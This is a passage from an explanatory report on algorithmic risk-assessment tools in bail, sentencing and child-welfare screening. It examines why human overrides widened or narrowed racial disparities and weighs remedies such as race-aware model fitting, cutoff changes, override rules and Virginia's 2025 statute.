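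The release rate in Kentucky rose at first, but within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. Judges varied widely in how much they complied. Some gave lenient bail to more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, others almost never did, and the median judge did so for 37 percent. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, also departed from release recommendations, as much as 66 percent of the time.

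### Recommendations as political cover

Most Kentucky judges already used risk levels, so they learned little new about individual defendants from the recommendation. Albright suggests that it changed their decisions by protecting them from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release.

In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when:

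*Chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention*

Misconduct means missing court or getting arrested again. "Blame" is the damage to the judge's reputation if this happens after a lenient decision, and the "cost of detention" is how bad the judge thinks it is to keep someone in jail. In the model, nobody blames a judge for misconduct by a defendant who had to post bail.

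Suppose, with invented figures, that money bail leads to detention 40 percent of the time and that a judge counts a release that goes wrong as twice as bad as a detention. The judge will then require money bail from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 20 percent (0.4 × 1 ÷ 2). If a recommendation removes a fifth of the blame for a release that goes wrong, this threshold rises to 25 percent, and defendants with risks between 20 and 25 percent get lenient bail. For a similar judge in a county where the recommendation removes only a twentieth of the blame, the threshold rises to about 21 percent. The two judges would respond differently to the same recommendation even if they held the same beliefs about every defendant.

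Judges have good reason to worry about blame. Stevenson and Doleac note that 29 states, including Kentucky, elect their trial judges. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but they rarely hear about a detained person who would have caused no trouble. Albright cites reports that New York City judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

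Political cover is a plausible explanation for the Kentucky results, but there are others. Judges may have felt a duty to do what the legislature asked, or found it easier to accept a default than to justify departing from it. They may also have taken the recommendation as a sign that a moderate risk was fairly small, since they knew that a moderate-risk defendant was riskier than a low-risk one but not how likely either was to miss court.

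Elections provide a more direct test of how judges respond to public pressure. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges facing competitive partisan elections are much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions return to normal soon afterward, with little change in misconduct. Judges' compliance can therefore change even when the tool does not. It is less clear that judges used the recommendations to protect themselves from criticism, because those who wanted to look tough might have detained more high-risk defendants anyway.

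Political cover can explain Kentucky's racial gap only if recommendations protect judges less in counties with more Black defendants. Albright suggests that lenient reforms may face more public scrutiny in racially mixed places. Feigenberg and Miller found that punishment was most severe where about 40 percent of defendants were Black, and Kentucky's most racially mixed counties are near that share.

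Albright tested other explanations by controlling for judges' experience, race and gender, election competition, past misconduct rates, and local crime and population. The link between a judge's share of Black defendants and the judge's response stayed about the same size, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included whether the county was rural. Judges in cities may have responded less for reasons unrelated to race, such as established bail routines that were harder to change. The evidence that responses differed between counties is therefore stronger than the evidence that political cover explains why.

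### Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County

When people override a tool, they can also make outcomes less unequal than the tool's scores alone would. Fogliato and colleagues studied this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or become the subject of another report.

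The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for each outcome, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. During the period studied, 92.5 percent of reports had a score. If any child had an out-of-home placement score of 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. Other scores did not require approval.

Some of the scores shown to workers were wrong because a technical fault sometimes made database queries return zero for facts that were in a family's records. This let the researchers test whether workers followed the tool blindly. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers saw.

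After the county introduced the tool, workers' decisions matched its scores more closely, but workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They still investigated cases that a faulty score had rated too low. They were slightly inclined to defer to the tool when closing a case required a supervisor's approval.

Adopting the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. Workers did not override it significantly more for one racial group than for another, but disparities in their decisions were substantially smaller than if the county had followed the tool alone. Fogliato and colleagues attribute this to workers using information other than the score.

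Overrides can reduce a gap without favoring either group. In an invented example, following the tool in every case would mean investigating 60 percent of reports about Black families and 40 percent of reports about white families. Workers follow it in half of all cases, chosen without regard to race. In the other half they rely on what the caller said, which leads them to investigate 50 percent of reports about each group. Overall, they investigate 55 percent of reports about Black families and 45 percent of those about white families. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 10, even though workers override the tool equally often for both groups, in a quarter of cases.

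The county's workers made less unequal decisions than the tool would have, but introducing the tool did not reduce existing disparities. In Kentucky, by contrast, the racial gap grew after the law and was larger than full compliance would have produced.

### Bail judges who override well, and those who do not

Other information helps only if people use it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the data come from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a score for the risk of pretrial misconduct, a recommendation on release, and other reports on the defendant.

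Angelova and colleagues developed methods to estimate the accuracy of judges' overrides despite missing outcomes for detained defendants. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed more likely to use information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

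An average across all the judges would hide this difference. A city's racial gap could change little overall because some judges reduce it and others increase it, even though a defendant's chances depend on which judge hears the case. The finding that most overrides were no better than random is also little evidence about racial disparities by itself, because overrides that are useless for predicting misconduct can still fall more often on one group.

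The randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found no significant racial difference in the score's effect on judges' errors. But it compared cases within a single county, so it could not have detected the main reason the gap grew in Kentucky, which was that counties responded differently. A state could run accurate trials in every county, find no racial difference in any of them, and still see its overall gap widen.

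### Information, feedback, incentives and the recommendation itself

Allegheny's workers had more information than Kentucky's judges. They could hear the caller's account and look through hundreds of pieces of administrative data, which helped them notice when a score did not fit a family's history. Kentucky's judges relied on a short phone summary that might include a description of the incident from the police report. Officers did not normally mention race on the calls Albright listened to, but names could suggest it, and judges' forms listed it at the time of the law.

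Extra information can still be misleading. Judges in Virginia had information beyond the score, but their overrides still showed racial gaps. Crowd workers often seemed to count criminal history twice. Extra facts help most when they correct the score or add something it leaves out. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the guidelines recommendation. For violent offenses, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was too low but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. People may therefore correct errors in one direction more than the other.

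Judges also get one-sided feedback, because they can see their mistakes only when a release goes wrong, and each of these is a reason to be stricter. In child welfare, an unnecessary investigation can end with a finding that the child was safe. Workers who are told the result could learn when they have been too cautious, and could also learn to distrust a tool that keeps making the same mistake.

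The people who appoint judges or supervise workers can influence how those judges and workers respond to risk assessments. Stevenson and Doleac's brief contrasts Kentucky and Virginia with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. New Jersey's governors appoint its judges, and both governors in office during the reform supported it. This is only one comparison, and the reform made many other changes, so the governors' support may not explain the drop. But judges who expect support for following a recommendation have less reason to ignore it when releasing someone seems politically risky.

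A recommendation's effect also depends on which action it makes easier. Kentucky's law encouraged leniency for nine in ten defendants, far more than judges had been releasing without money bail, so even small differences in compliance could create a large gap. Allegheny's strongest recommendation was to investigate, and it applied only to the highest placement scores. Albright cites Hausman's research on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the government removed release recommendations from its risk tool, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time. If officials are cautious about releasing people on their own authority, removing a recommendation to release may matter as much as adding one.

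## What changing the inputs, the cutoff or the override rules would do

A state that wants a smaller racial gap could change the facts that go into the score, the outcome it predicts, the cutoff, or the rules for overriding it. Little of the evidence on these changes comes from working courts. Virginia dropped two contested inputs, and New York City replaced its bail tool. Most of the other evidence comes from simulations on old court records or from experiments with crowd workers, and some popular ideas are still proposals.

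### Dropping inputs that correlate with race

Critics most often ask developers to remove inputs that correlate with race. Yang and Dobbie surveyed eight widely used tools and found no consistent principle behind what developers remove. All eight leave out race and count past crime in some form. Six leave out education, employment or both. The US Parole Commission dropped employment, education and family characteristics from its score because they were "heavily correlated with race", but it kept prior convictions and incarcerations.

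In New York City court data, Yang and Dobbie found that all 11 inputs they tested, including the current charge, correlated with race. A tool that excluded every input correlated with race could not have used any of them.

Developers can remove just the most objectionable inputs, but this discards information that helps distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people of the same race. The remaining inputs may then gain some of the weight of those removed, so the racial gap in scores can persist. Virginia removed employment and marital status from its risk assessment, with no detectable effect on racial disparities in sentences.

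### Using race to set the weights but not to score anyone

Yang and Dobbie would keep the correlated inputs and remove only the part of their weight that stands in for race. Their method has two steps:

*Fitting: outcome = a + b × inputs + c × Black + error*

*Scoring: predicted risk = a + b × inputs + c × (average of Black)*

In the first step, the variable "Black" is 1 or 0 for each person in the training data. In the second, every defendant is given the variable's average value, so two people with the same record get the same score. The official filling in the worksheet doesn't need to know the defendant's race.

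If the developer leaves race out of the first step, the weight on an input becomes:

*b without race = b + c × α*

Here α measures how strongly the input is correlated with race. In a hypothetical example from Yang and Dobbie, 40 of 50 Black defendants and 15 of 50 white defendants have a criminal record. When the model includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted chance of missing court, and being Black adds 33.0. Black people make up 72.7 percent of defendants with a record and 22.2 percent of those without one, and α is the difference, about 0.505. When the model leaves out race, the weight on a record rises to 0.541 + 0.330 × 0.505, or about 0.71. Nearly a quarter of that weight comes from the correlation between having a record and race.

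The race-blind model gives the Black defendants an average risk of 67 percent and the white defendants 32 percent. The two-step method narrows the gap, with averages of 64 and 37 percent. The rest of the gap comes from the difference in records, which the method does not remove.

Yang and Dobbie also propose a second version, which fits the weights on white defendants only and applies them to everyone. They reason that if biased policing distorts Black defendants' records, data on white defendants may give a more accurate estimate of what a record predicts.

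They tested both versions on 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, all involving Black or white men whom courts had released before trial. The table converts their results into the difference between white and Black release rates if a court released the lowest-risk 50, 70 or 90 percent of these men.

| How the model uses race | 50% released | 70% released | 90% released |
|---|---|---|---|
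| In both fitting and scoring | 33.4 points | 26.1 | 9.8 |
| Not at all | 17.3 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| In fitting only | 14.8 | 13.9 | 7.4 |
| Weights from white defendants only | 15.1 | 15.6 | 6.6 |

At a 50 percent release rate, using race to fit the model but not to make predictions closes about a seventh of the gap that the race-blind model leaves. Accuracy barely falls, with 8.40 percent of released defendants missing court instead of 8.38 percent. The gap shrinks only slightly because leaving out race had barely distorted the weights. For example, being ten years older lowered the predicted chance of missing court by 2.8 points in the race-blind model and 2.6 points in the corrected one. Raising the release rate from 50 to 90 percent shrinks the gap far more than either method does.

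Yang and Dobbie estimate that the first method would have released 3,500 more Black defendants over the period. This seems too high. The figure is about 0.92% of all 379,048 defendants who had a bail hearing, but the 0.92-point increase is in the Black share of *released* defendants, and only half of all defendants would be released. Applying the increase to that half gives about 1,700.

The method also cannot correct for uneven patrols like those in the imaginary city from the section on arrest data. A prior drug arrest there predicted rearrest equally well for Black and white defendants, because the prior arrest and the rearrest both depended on where police patrolled. Adding race to the model would therefore not have changed the weight on prior arrests.

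In 2020 Yang and Dobbie knew of no tool that used either version. Virginia's Sentencing Commission may now do something similar. It says it readjusted its points to reflect omitted demographic factors, but without a formula it is hard to tell whether its method is similar.

### When a race-blind score overstates Black defendants' risk

Some researchers would also use race in scoring. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and all arrests of white residents are genuine. A race-blind model has to treat every arrest as equally informative, while a model that uses race can give less weight to arrests of minority defendants.

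Suppose 40 percent of people with a genuine arrest reoffend, compared with 20 percent of people whom police arrested by mistake. If all the white defendants' arrests were genuine and half of the Black defendants' arrests were mistaken, white defendants with an arrest have a 40 percent risk and Black defendants with an arrest have a 30 percent risk. If the two groups are the same size, a race-blind model gives everyone with an arrest a score of 35 percent, which is five points too high for the Black defendants. The two-step method would not fix this, because it also gives an arrest the same weight for everyone.

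The argument depends on accurate records of who reoffends. If further false arrests raised Black defendants' recorded reoffending rate from 30 to 40 percent, the data would show no difference between the two groups for the model to correct.

The New York data offer some support for the idea that a past record can predict less for Black defendants. Each past failure to appear raised the estimated chance of missing court again by 2.8 percentage points among white defendants and by 2.4 points in the full data, where three quarters of the defendants were Black. But Black defendants were 3.5 points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same inputs, so using race in scoring hurt them overall. At a 50 percent release rate, it nearly doubled the gap. In Kentucky, the errors of the widely used Public Safety Assessment favored white defendants at some scores and Black defendants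 at others, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan, so a more accurate model would not reliably help either group.

### Legal and moral objections to using race

Under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, courts apply *strict scrutiny* to the government's racial classifications, even those meant to help a disadvantaged group. The government must show that the classification serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which is difficult. Ho and Xiang (2020) warn in *Affirmative Algorithms* that recent case law bars "formal, quantitative weights for race regardless of purpose". (Daniel Ho is not the author of the Virginia study.) A score that added or subtracted points by race would clearly be open to legal challenge.

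Yang and Dobbie argue that their method should survive a legal challenge because it never treats two defendants differently because of their race. They point out that courts have not applied strict scrutiny to every official use of race. For example, the census records race, police use it in descriptions of suspects, and legislators may be aware of it when drawing electoral districts. Some legal scholars reply that adjusting a model by race is still explicit discrimination, even if it is meant to prevent discrimination.

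The legal climate has become less favorable to the two-step method since 2020, when universities could still treat race as a "plus factor" in admissions. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The method is easier to defend than those policies were because it gives no one points for race, but a state that adopted it would probably be sued.

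The moral disagreement is similar. Some hold that sorting people by race is wrong in itself, so two men with the same record should get the same score. Others hold that the wrong is the harm to a disadvantaged group, so a racial classification that reduces this harm is acceptable. The philosopher and legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, whom Yang and Dobbie cite, argues that treating someone as an individual can require attention to race, because race affects what can be inferred from a person's record, as in the city with false arrests.

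But in New York, the more accurate model would have raised a Black man's predicted risk above that of a white man with the same record. Anyone who defends race-aware scoring on grounds of accuracy would have to accept that result. Someone who wants to use race only when it lowers Black defendants' scores needs a different argument.

### Predicting a different outcome

Developers could also change what the score predicts. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest predicting serious offenses, where police have less discretion, or convictions instead of arrests. The racial gap can vary widely between outcomes, even for the same defendants. In the New York data, 16 percent of Black defendants and 10 percent of white defendants missed court, while 30 and 19 percent were arrested again. A tool that predicts rearrest therefore starts with a racial gap of 11 percentage points in the outcome, compared with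 six for a tool that predicts missed court appearances.

Predicting only violent offenses would exclude drug arrests, which probably depend most on where police patrol. The record would still be biased, because in the police data from 16 states discussed earlier, a smaller share of known violent offenses led to an arrest when the offender was Black. Violent offenses are also rarer, so developers would have fewer cases to learn from.

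In Virginia, such a change would probably affect which defendants fall below the low-risk cutoff more than how many do, because the state originally set the cutoff to capture a fixed share of defendants. There is little evidence on how it would affect the racial gap in sentences, because the studies discussed here did not test a change of outcome in a working court.

### Moving the cutoff

New York City changed both the model and the cutoff of its risk assessment tool in November 2019. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, whose research center helped build the new tool, the old one, in use since 2003, recommended release for 32 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants. The new tool recommended release for 83.9 percent of Black defendants and 83.5 percent of white defendants. City officials had chosen the cutoff by estimating how many more people judges could release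 without increasing the rate of missed court dates.

Some of this improvement probably came from the cutoff alone. In the simulation above, the racial gap for a race-blind model fell from 17 to 8 points when the release rate rose from 50 to 90 percent. When nearly everyone is eligible for release, the rates for different groups can't differ as much. But the simulated gap did not disappear, so the new model may also have helped.

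Although the recommendations were nearly equal, judges' decisions produced a 3-point gap in release in favor of white defendants. This gap is not directly comparable to the earlier 9-point gap, which was in recommendations. New York also ended money bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies in January 2020, which makes it hard to isolate the tool's net effect.

#### Different cutoffs by race

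A more direct approach is to give each racial group its own cutoff. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Yang and Dobbie discuss, propose making the most accurate predictions possible and then choosing cutoffs that produce the desired racial mix. This achieves a given mix with fewer mistakes than making the model less accurate would.

Yang and Dobbie favor separate cutoffs by race on statistical grounds but doubt that they are legal. They point to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The city discarded the results because no Black candidate would have been immediately eligible for promotion. White and Hispanic firefighters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that the city had violated employment law by acting on the basis of race without strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Separate cutoffs would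 treat people differently by race even more plainly than discarding the results did. The legal scholar Jason Bent disagrees, arguing that repairing a biased algorithm differs from throwing out a test.

Even if courts allowed this remedy, it might achieve little in Virginia. The earlier estimate suggests that closing the whole score gap there would narrow the racial gap in incarceration by less than one point.

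#### Treating people on both sides more alike

A state could instead treat people just below and just above the cutoff more alike, which doesn't require classifying anyone by race. If missing the recommendation raises a defendant's chance of incarceration by three percentage points instead of six, the same racial gap in scores adds half as much to the racial gap in incarceration.

In the Virginia simulations, jailing low-risk defendants instead of releasing them narrowed the racial gap, but only by taking leniency away. The state could instead offer more leniency to defendants who score above the cutoff. Virginia's 2021 rule on remorse and acceptance of responsibility moved in this direction, because it applies whatever the defendant's score. But judges have to decide who is remorseful, so the rule also gives them more room to treat people with the same score differently.

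### Rules for overrides

#### Written reasons

Virginia's judges have to give a reason when they grant leniency that the tool did not recommend, but not when they refuse leniency that it recommended. Most judges who answered Garrett and Monahan's survey expected that requiring a reason for these refusals too would increase alternative sentences.

The rule could still widen the overall racial gap because, in the earlier figures, 53 percent of white defendants and 42 percent of Black defendants are low risk. If the rule raised diversion by ten points for every low-risk defendant, the overall diversion rate would rise by 1.1 points more for white defendants than for Black defendants. To offset this, the rule would also have to shrink the override gap among low-risk defendants by about 2.3 points, which may be most of that gap.

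In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason for refusing lenient bail, but two words were enough, and the racial gap grew after the law took effect. Kentucky introduced this requirement together with the recommendation, so it is unclear how written reasons alone affected the gap.

#### Prompts and feedback

Ho, who wrote the larger Virginia study, suggests that judges should pause and reconsider when they depart from the tool, according to a Tulane University announcement. Ho also proposes better training for the system and "feedback loops between judges and policymakers". The announcement includes no tests of these proposals.

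The closest evidence comes from Green and Chen's study of crowd workers. Asking the workers for their own estimate before showing them the score cut the racial difference in overrides by about three quarters, while showing them what had happened to each defendant nearly doubled that difference. Feedback about a judge's overall pattern might work better than feedback about individual defendants, but this is a guess.

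Ludwig and Mullainathan warn against treating every override as a mistake. A judge may have information that the tool lacks, but it is hard to help the judge recognize when that information improves the prediction. Medical researchers have tested different ways of presenting an algorithm's output to doctors, and some led to better diagnoses than either the doctor or the algorithm achieved alone. There is much less evidence of this kind for judges.

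#### Publishing override rates by race

Virginia's Commission already collects the scores and sentences needed to publish override rates by race. But rates for individual judges would be close to useless because each judge has so few cases. In fiscal year 2025 the tool recommended about 2,070 defendants for an alternative, or roughly 13 per judge. If half were Black, a typical judge would have six or seven recommended defendants of each race in a year, and one unusual case could change the judge's override rate for that race by about 15 percentage points.

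Rates for the state's 31 judicial circuits would still be noisy because each would have about 67 recommended defendants. Statewide, one year of data could measure the racial gap to within about four points, and several years would be much more informative. Publication might also change judges' behavior, but the Virginia studies did not test this.

#### Less discretion

A state could stop most overrides by making the recommendation binding. Whether this narrows the racial gap depends on whether overrides add to the score gap or offset it. In Kentucky, full compliance would have left a much smaller gap than judges' actual decisions did. In Allegheny County, following the child-welfare tool alone would have made the gap larger. In simulations for Virginia, the effect on incarceration can be positive or negative, depending on what sentence low-risk defendants receive.

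More places in treatment programs could change sentences without restricting judges. According to *Assessing Risk*, the likelihood of an alternative sentence without jail was 44 percent in the Virginia jurisdictions with the fewest treatment resources and 71 percent in those with the most. The difference may have other causes, such as more lenient judges in the jurisdictions with more treatment. The figures aren't broken down by race, so they can't show which racial groups would benefit from an expansion.

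### Loomis and the limits on using a score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how far a judge may rely on COMPAS. Eric Loomis, charged over a drive-by shooting, pleaded no contest to taking a car and guilty to fleeing an officer. COMPAS rated him high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, and the sentencing judge relied partly on that rating. Loomis argued that the tool's secret formula and its use of gender violated his right to due process.

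All seven Wisconsin Supreme Court justices ruled against Loomis, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). But MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports that the court barred judges from using the score as the sole factor or to determine how severe a sentence should be, and said they should explain that it is one factor among many. A Wisconsin court therefore could not make the score binding at sentencing.

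The court also addressed race, although Loomis had focused on secrecy and gender. According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the court acknowledged that ProPublica's analysis and others had raised concerns about how the risk factors correlate with race. It also acknowledged that Wisconsin had not tested the tool on its own population. A warning like this leaves judges to decide how to handle the correlation. One judge might discount a Black defendant's high score while another ignores the warning, so the warning could widen or narrow the override gap.

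### Federal policy on disparate impact

A racial gap in scores does not by itself violate the Equal Protection Clause. A challenger has to show that the state classified people by race or acted with a discriminatory purpose, which is difficult when developers left race out of the inputs. *Disparate-impact* rules can make a policy unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them.

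The federal government has been abandoning its disparate-impact rules. Under an April 2025 executive order, agencies are to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ drops disparate impact liability from Title VI*. In December the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers programs that receive federal money. The department will no longer investigate such claims, according to *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has since adopted a similar rule for its programs.

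This matters for courts and probation departments that receive federal grants. Private plaintiffs have not been able to sue under the Title VI disparate-impact regulations since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, so enforcement depended on federal agencies. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* argues that laws against intentional discrimination are inadequate for algorithms because most algorithms are not deliberately designed to discriminate. The score gap fits that description well. The override gap is different because a judge who treats two people with the same score differently because of race is discriminating in the traditional sense, though this is very hard to prove from one defendant's sentence.

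### Virginia's 2025 statute

Virginia passed a law in 2025 on algorithms in criminal justice. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools* (2025), section 19.2-11.14 of the Code of Virginia, defines an AI-based tool as any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyzes data and generates recommendations or predictions. The definition includes "decision support systems", so it probably covers the state's sentencing worksheet, even though a person can add up the points by hand.

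The law's one operative paragraph reserves decisions about pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation, parole and several other matters to the judge or other official in charge, and forbids making any of them without a human decision-maker. It also makes the use of a tool's recommendation or prediction subject to "any challenge or objection permitted by law".

For sentencing, the law mostly confirms what Virginia already did. Judges could reject the recommendation before 2025, and the racial gap in overrides arose while they had that freedom. The law would prevent the state from diverting low-risk defendants automatically, but it would probably still allow a strong presumption for diversion if a judge made the final decision.

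The right to object also does little to address the override gap, because it applies to the use of a recommendation. A defendant whom the tool did not recommend for probation could object that the judge relied on a flawed score. But a Black defendant whom the tool recommended for probation and the judge sent to jail was harmed because the judge did not follow the recommendation, and the statute gives that defendant no new ground for a challenge. The statute also does not mention race, require judges to explain overrides, or require the Commission to report them.
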